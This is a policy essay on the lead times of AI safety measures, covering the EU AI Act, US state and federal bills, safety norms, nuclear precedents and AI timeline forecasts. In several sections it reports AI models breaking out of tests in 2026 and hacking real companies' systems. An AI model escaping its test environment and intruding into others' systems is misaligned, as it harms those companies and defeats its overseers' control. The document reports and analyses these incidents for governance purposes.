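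The same amendment also added a ban that took effect much faster than the rest of the Act. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women and children, which caused an international outcry. Lawmakers responded by banning AI systems that produce such images without consent, if the systems were built for that purpose or their developers failed to take reasonable precautions. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the outcry. Its supporters didn't need to start a new law because they could add the ban to one already going through Parliament.

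### Why the standards were late

The AI Act sets requirements for companies and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. For example, it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, and a standard is supposed to spell out what that involves and how to check it. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but if a company follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it has met the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

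In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the deadline. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request, partly because the final Act differed from the draft on which the Commission had based it. The new request covered ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Its deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which the standards bodies also missed.

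The first standard, EN 18286, describes the internal procedures a company needs to manage the quality of its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026) and had published it by the end of July. It gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The other standards were still in development that month.

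The Commission described the subject matter as "technically complex and novel", which is plausible. The engineers who wrote the American boiler code in 1915 could draw on a century of experience with boilers, whereas there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system is robust enough to screen job applicants. Experts must also find time to work on standards. One EU programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts in digital standards, or about €8,000 each, which covers only a small part of an expert's working year. More money might therefore help, but researchers would still need to develop the missing measurement methods.

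Besides the bottleneck in standards, the amending regulation cites delays by member states in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act. These authorities are "meso-institutions" in Ménard and Martino's sense.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to apply once the standards and other support were ready, or by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and Council made the dates fixed instead. A flexible date would have protected companies from having to comply without guidance. But many of the experts who write standards work for companies that the rules will bind, and those companies would have had a reason to let the work drag on. The fixed date seems the better choice, although the EU had a fixed date before and gave it up.

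### A code of practice instead of standards

General-purpose models have no such standards, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. Their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead. Independent experts started drafting it in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code was about ten weeks late, but it took ten months, compared with more than three years for the first standard. The experts who led the drafting could settle the text themselves, while standards bodies seek consensus and then ask their national members to vote.

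The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to publish a summary of their safety framework where necessary, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents to the Commission. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A developer can offer its adherence to the code as evidence that it is following the law, but this doesn't give it a presumption of conformity, as following a listed standard would. With that presumption, if the Commission suspected that the developer had tested a model too little, the Commission would have to prove that the testing fell short of the law.

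This weaker protection gives companies less reason to sign. But it may suit a technology that changes every few months, because a regulator can more easily ask for better tests when the ones in the code become outdated. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in December 2026 and they took as long as the first one, they would gain legal effect in May 2030. Frontier developers will probably rely on the code for years.

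### California and New York

American states have passed laws on frontier models much faster than the EU, but only after removing the most demanding requirements. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, whose computing and cost thresholds could have become outdated within a few years. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire an outside auditor every year, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them.

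Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in January, and he added transparency duties to it in July. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require audits or a shutdown mechanism, and it doesn't let the state block a release.

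New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and in June passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the law closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

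Like the earlier fast rules, the two laws required little new work, since most large developers were already publishing safety frameworks. The laws mainly make that practice mandatory, so their short lead times are weak evidence of how long a more demanding law would take. They also do little to strengthen weak promises. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, but the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

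### Congress in 2026

Members of Congress have disagreed over whether a federal law should replace these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The idea returned on 4 June 2026 in a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left laws on their use in place. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

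In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft defined catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds closely match those in SB 53, so a state law less than a year old was already a model for federal legislation.

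Obernolte wanted a clear national framework that would spare developers from following different rules in each state. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. His objection would be stronger if the federal rules took two years to start working, because states would lose most of their powers over AI development before anything effective had replaced them. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as Trahan's office proposed, would only partly solve this problem.

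Senate talks on an AI safety bill went from gaining momentum to stalling in less than three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have had a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled,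 according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

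Sacks has a point about cost, since a large company can pay for evaluators more easily than a small one can. But the proposed wait would most burden the leading developers, including Anthropic. A more practical difficulty is finding people to judge the model before the wait ends. The FDA faced a similar deadline under the drug law of 1938, and it depended on one determined reviewer to keep thalidomide off the market. A new AI regulator would need people who could do the same job within months of its creation.

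*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft; the MONITOR Act; and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the June House draft and the September Senate draft would have.

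Congress hadn't passed any of the bills and had little time left to do so. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Did the 2026 incidents open a window?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported a similar incident involving a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported one involving Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). An opportunity to legislate seemed to open soon afterwards. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat,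 pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

The content of the proposals also changed. The June House draft relied mainly on publication and penalties, while the September Senate draft and all three December proposals would let the government stop a release. By then, several conditions for a window were in place. Congress had worked-out proposals and state laws to copy, and Amodei, the head of a leading developer, was asking for regulation.

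But the timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the change. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft eight weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the push for a federal law had already begun. AI was also advancing quickly in 2026, which could have alarmed legislators without any break-ins. The incidents were weaker focusing events than an oil spill or a reactor accident because they caused little visible harm, and the companies learned of them first and chose how to describe them. Despite the alarm, the Senate talks stalled over questions that the incidents didn't settle, such as who should test the models.

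It is too early to conclude that Congress missed the window to legislate. Congress passed the steamboat law ten weeks after the Moselle exploded, but took about 17 months to pass an oil pollution law after the Exxon Valdez spill. At that slower pace, a law prompted by Anthropic's first disclosure would pass in December 2027, so four months without a law is weak evidence that there is no window. A better test will be whether the next Congress considers legislation on the power to block releases once the incidents are no longer in the news.

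The incidents probably did more to speed up measures that didn't need Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline is less than four months after September's White House accord, though the auditors will lack a regulator's legal powers.

### Lead times by stage

Intervals in the table run from one calendar month to another. "Adoption" means publication for EU laws, the governor's signature for state laws, and approval or publication for the standard and the code. The bans in the first row are those in the 2021 proposal.

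| Measure | Starting point | Months to adoption | Further months to legal effect | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain AI uses | Proposal, April 2021 | 39 | 7 | 46 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, with fines | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| EU high-risk rules, uses such as recruitment | Proposal, April 2021 | 39 | 41 | 80 |
| EU high-risk rules, AI in products | Proposal, April 2021 | 39 | 49 | 88 |
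| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Outcry over Grok, January 2026 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| First EU standard | Request, May 2023 | 37 | 4 | 41 |
| EU code of practice | Start of drafting, September 2024 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| US federal law | House draft, June 2026 | Not adopted after 6 | – | – |

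The totals depend on the starting point. SB 53 took 23 months if the count begins with SB 1047, which seems fairer because SB 1047's veto and the experts' report shaped SB 53. The table also leaves out bills that never passed. Companies don't always change their behaviour on the date a law takes effect, since some prepare early and others wait until a regulator checks.

The slowest of the adopted measures took just over seven years. That is less than the ten-year minimum Joskow gives for formal rules, and much less than Williamson's estimate of decades or centuries. Those estimates are misleading as predictions of how long a single AI statute will take.

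The AI laws in the EU, California and New York relied largely on existing institutions and methods. The EU has written short safety laws backed by technical standards since 1985, and the AI Act copied that method. California and New York used their existing legislatures, courts and attorneys general. The measures slowed down where they needed something new, such as a way to measure an AI system's robustness or a national authority to enforce the rules.

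All three proposals in Congress would need a new regulator. If Congress passed one of them in June 2027 and enforcement took as long to begin as it did for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, the regulator could start penalising developers in July 2029.

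## Which AI safety measures depend on norms and trust?

Four kinds of AI safety measure fail without norms or trust: a safety culture in AI companies, a professional duty of care among engineers, a shared refusal to build or use certain systems, and an international agreement to slow AI development. Written rules can support all four, but a reporting policy does little if staff expect to be fired for using it, and a treaty does little if each side expects the other to cheat. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down, but their companies' actions changed much less.

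### Safety culture in AI companies

In a company with a safety culture, staff report problems because they expect managers to act on the reports and not punish them for speaking up. Incident reporting laws also depend on this expectation, because staff usually learn of problems first.

In aviation, a rule helped create the trust that pilots needed to report their mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the reports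 in April 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives penalties for most accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days. NASA's scheme was running within 16 months of the crash, partly because pilots had to trust only NASA.

AI companies already have some rules of this kind. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. There is less evidence that managers listen. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry. He accused the two companies of "gambling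 with our lives", though one resignation is weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees.

An AI company could copy some practices from other industries within weeks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them recommends that developers decide in advance which events staff must report. Another would require developers to show that certain risks are below a preset threshold, a standard principle of nuclear safety. Staff will judge such rules by what happens to the first few people who use them, so building a culture around the rules takes longer than writing them. The American nuclear operators' institute took almost a decade to show that it could discipline a member.

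### A professional duty of care

A profession has a duty of care when its members regard some conduct as careless regardless of what their employer wants. Licences make the duty easier to follow. A structural engineer who won't approve an unsafe design can point out that signing it could end their career. The employer can't easily find a replacement, because any other licensed engineer would run the same risk.

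AI engineers don't need a licence, and software engineers have shown little interest in one. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it after five sittings, and the boards dropped it in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a code of ethics that calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, but programmers can work without joining. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas and showed the code to some of them. Seeing the code made no detectable difference to their decisions. Reading a code is a much weaker influence than years of training among colleagues who take it seriously, so the study is stronger evidence against written codes than against professional norms in general.

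A shared sense of duty among AI engineers therefore seems to be at an early stage. Many clearly worry about the risks, but they have no agreed list of things a competent engineer would refuse to do, and no body that could exclude someone for doing them.

### Refusing to build or use certain systems

If one company refuses to build an AI system, a competitor may build it instead. Refusing keeps the system from being built only if each developer expects the others to refuse too.

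Google's experience shows that staff can change one company's policy, but not necessarily for long or across the industry. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies continued the military work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

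The pattern was similar in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use and the US defence department named it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist the same pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Some engineers at rival companies thus shared a norm of refusal that their employers did not, but such a norm can matter only if staff are willing to leave.

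### Support for a slowdown, and what changed

Most Americans favour caution on AI. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. A Pew Research Center survey that June found 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In March 2026, an NBC News poll found 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

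People can give these answers without sacrificing anything. In the same Pew survey, 62% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. People can consistently use a chatbot and want it regulated, but their continued use means that companies don't yet lose many customers by moving fast. Public concern can instead influence companies through elections. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that legislators thought a crackdown on AI could win them votes before the November midterms.

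The clearest statement of support from inside the industry is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by the end of July. The signatories, who include chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warn that AI research may soon be automated and could then progress faster than people can control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they don't ask for a slowdown itself. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) says the tools would be used "if it ever becomes necessary".

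The signatories also promised nothing about their own conduct. The Chinese families who ended foot-binding pledged to change their own behavior, which made it safe for others to follow. The letter works more like the polls that helped groups in laboratory experiments abandon a harmful norm. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Engineers would come closer to the foot-binding pledge if they promised to stop certain work once a stated share of their counterparts at rival companies had made the same promise.

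On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that each company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that those countries' governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the essay. None of the endorsements that Berkowitz quotes includes a speed limit or a date.

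Anthropic committed only to the first step, and evaluators from METR had started work by mid-October. That makes the company easier to check but doesn't slow it down. The clearest slowdown came before the essay. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training after its agents escaped a test in July and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of September, OpenAI was presenting new products designed to act more independently and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

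Critics had opposite reasons for doubting the calls to slow down. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise regard the essay as a bid for favourable regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially if the company that is winning leads the effort. Sacks's test is fair for a company acting alone, but it misses the point of the proposal, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to lose if it goes first.

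The Trump administration has mostly left AI safety to the companies. September's White House accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, calls for independent oversight by company boards and outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", so it relies on a norm. In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His tone had softened since September, when he called fears of human extinction a hoax, but he had not accepted binding limits.

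### Would a pause take generations?

Pessimists can draw on institutional economics to argue that a pause is infeasible. A pause works only if every leading developer stops, and each will stop only if it trusts the others, including those in rival countries, to do the same. Trust is part of culture, which changes slowly. Joskow allowed at least a century for customs to change, and Grosjean found that empires that disappeared long ago still affect how much people trust one another. If AI becomes far more powerful within a few years, developers will not build the necessary trust in time for a pause.

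In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but for other reasons. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He therefore wants to slow development without stopping it.

The pessimists' argument is weakest in its step from trust to culture. A pause would need a fairly small number of officials and executives to expect one another to comply, rather than broad trust between the American and Chinese people. The American and Soviet governments signed the test ban of 1963 while deeply distrusting each other, and American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable within about eight years.

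Countries and companies have also held back many technologies without any deep change in culture. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Between 31 and 38 countries considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, for example, but most never built a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

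Maas suspects that such cases are more common than they look, because people remember the weapons that states built better than the projects they cancelled. People also tend to assume afterwards that a cancelled technology could never have worked.

These cases are limited evidence about AI because many of the projects ended for reasons other than danger. Infighting helped end a proposed Soviet computer network, and cost was a major factor against nuclear-powered aircraft. In 1963 the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then lost interest as communications satellites improved. Such cases show that a promising technology isn't inevitable, but they don't show that fear of a catastrophe will stop one. Maas accepts that motives are often hard to establish.

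Some countries that gave up nuclear weapons also had a powerful ally that protected or pressured them. The United States both protected and pressured South Korea and Taiwan. The United States and China have no such ally themselves.

Maas acknowledges the most serious difficulty, which is that restraint was easier when a technology had a distant, uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies earn money from each new model, and several of them compete at the frontier, so of these conditions only public dislike now seems to favour restraint.

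The collection also can't provide a success rate, because nobody has a full list of the technologies that people might have restrained but didn't. It does show that states and companies don't always build whatever gives them an advantage. It is a better precedent for limiting one dangerous use or design than for halting the whole field, and Maas does not argue that a halt would be wise.

### How far nuclear precedents carry over

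Hatz found that nuclear history rarely provides a model for AI regulators to copy. She still thinks the comparison is useful as a source of concepts for analysing rivalry, as a warning against approaches that failed, and as a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Vermeer noted that software is hard to monitor and that people don't agree about AI's danger. The works Hatz reviewed also repeatedly point out that private companies lead AI development and that AI changes faster than nuclear technology.

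Agreement about the danger has grown a little since her August 2025 review, because the heads of rival companies now say publicly that it justifies slowing down. Governments are further apart. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said at the countries' September summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

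The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for current AI proposals. Under the plan, the United States offered in 1946 to hand control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the offer as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals won't accept an agreement that makes one country's lead permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers negotiated once each could destroy the other.

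Amodei's plan has a similar weakness. Democratic countries would seek coordination with China while keeping controls on chip exports, and they would slow down by no more than the size of their lead. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request to stay in second place. Amodei might reply that China has more reason to negotiate while it is behind. But the Soviet Union was behind in 1946 and built its own bomb within three years.

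Nuclear history also gives little reason to expect fast institutional change. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency. She adds that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which weren't always the most reliable.

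Narrow forms of cooperation can start much sooner. Ding, also cited in Hatz's review, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing its secrets. A line for urgent messages exposes very little, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a similar channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round planned for November. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

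### What can replace trust?

Verification lets rivals rely on evidence instead of each other's word. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites, and some inspectors worked outside a missile factory for years. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

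The advanced chips used for training, which only a few companies can make, are the easiest part of AI to inspect. Hatz reports Baker's argument that AI treaties could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, also in the review, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Tracking chips also doesn't help once someone has copied a finished model.

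Counting chips would also not be enough to verify the kind of agreement that *Pacing the Frontier* describes. The signatories want to be able to slow automated AI research, which can run in the same data centres that serve customers. An inspector could know how many chips a building holds without knowing what they are used for. To find out, the inspector would need access to the company's software and records, which contain the secrets that rivals least want to share. A treaty that capped total computing power would be easier to check, but it would also restrict harmless uses.

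For each of the four norms, the table lists a faster substitute and what would still depend on trust or shared expectations. The pairings apply the evidence above and do not come from a published scheme.

| Measure | Faster substitute | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | Confidential reports to an outside body, with legal protection for staff | Managers who act on the reports |
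| Professional duty of care | Licences for the engineers who approve a release | Judgement in cases the rules don't cover |
| Refusal to build or use a system | A legal ban that also binds competitors | A government willing to limit its own use |
| International limit | Chip tracking and inspectors in data centres | Agreement on what counts as a breach |

Legal bans look like the best substitute for refusal norms when a harm is easy to define. The EU's ban on AI systems for making sexual images without consent, for example, took only about 11 months. A licensing system for engineers would probably take longer, because someone would first have to define competent practice.

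Embedded evaluators reduce the need for trust between companies, since each could learn from an outsider whether its competitors were keeping a promise. The companies would have to trust the evaluators instead, and evaluators who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to accuse it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR's staff lack.

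Even if competing companies in the same country trusted each other, an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. A full exemption would probably require an act of Congress. But the US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and early in the Covid pandemic it promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

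## How should effort be divided when nobody knows how much time is left?

People working on AI safety should divide their effort between fast and slow measures, with the largest share going to those that can take effect within a few years. Such measures have a reasonable chance of helping whether powerful AI arrives soon or late, while the slowest ones can help only if it arrives late. Forecasts also change too quickly to justify planning around a single date. In 2026, one well-known group of forecasters went from finding AI progress slower than in its scenario to finding it faster within nine months.

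### Short and long forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that something close to this is now likely. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

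Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. A straight-line extrapolation of the trend gave July or September 2027, while one based on workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

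Much depends on METR's figure, but it has weaknesses. METR would not be surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted its most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't establish why their own model had been so far off.

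The group's earlier updates show how unstable such forecasts are. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. By November, the group put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario. A law based on the February figures would still have been in committee at that point.

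Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects advanced AI later than Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the two discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that this will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it can. His middle estimate for full automation is 2040.

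### Slow institutions may also slow AI's effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades. They think that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. A hospital may need years to test a diagnostic system and retrain its staff, however good the system is. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean that the effects will be small.

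On this view, slow institutions are partly a protection. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so people have many chances to intervene. They therefore worry less about the speed of development. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call for serious institutional reform. If AI finds many more candidate drugs, for example, they would look for ways to speed up drug testing instead of accepting slow trials.

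*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects at first don't prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. The break-ins of 2026 are another difficulty. They happened during testing, not while customers were using the models, so at least some harms can occur without waiting for slow adoption.

Narayanan has since stated the limits of the argument more clearly. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). He doubts that automating research tasks alone will cause one, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. In a note about Anthropic's automation figures, he argues that a fully closed loop with no people in it would be a better target for regulation than the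 amount of computing power a company uses. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. That is evidence against the shortest forecasts, though the next models may do better.

These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. An AI company could automate its research in 2027, the economy could reach full automation in 2040, and hospitals could still be reorganising in 2050. Someone choosing a safety measure needs to know when it has to be working. A rule about automated research inside AI companies may have to be working within a year or two. A rule about AI in hospitals has to be working by the time hospitals adopt AI widely, which could be much later even if Lifland and colleagues are right about automated research.

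### A formula for comparing measures

Ordinary expected-value arithmetic gives a simple way to compare measures with different lead times:

expected benefit = effect if in force × chance it is in force in time × chance it survives until needed

A measure's effect can be expressed in any unit, such as the number of serious incidents it would prevent. The chance that a measure is in force in time depends on its lead time and on how soon it is needed.

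The table applies the formula to three measures, using invented numbers. A company could install monitoring software within six months, but might later drop it. A testing law would take three years and be harder to undo. A professional norm against careless releases would take 15 years, have the largest effect and last longest.

| | Monitoring software | Testing law | Professional norm |
|---|---|---|---|
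| Effect if in force | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Lead time | 6 months | 3 years | 15 years |
| Chance it survives | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance of enough time, short forecast | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Expected benefit, short forecast** | **5.8** | **8.1** | **2.9** |
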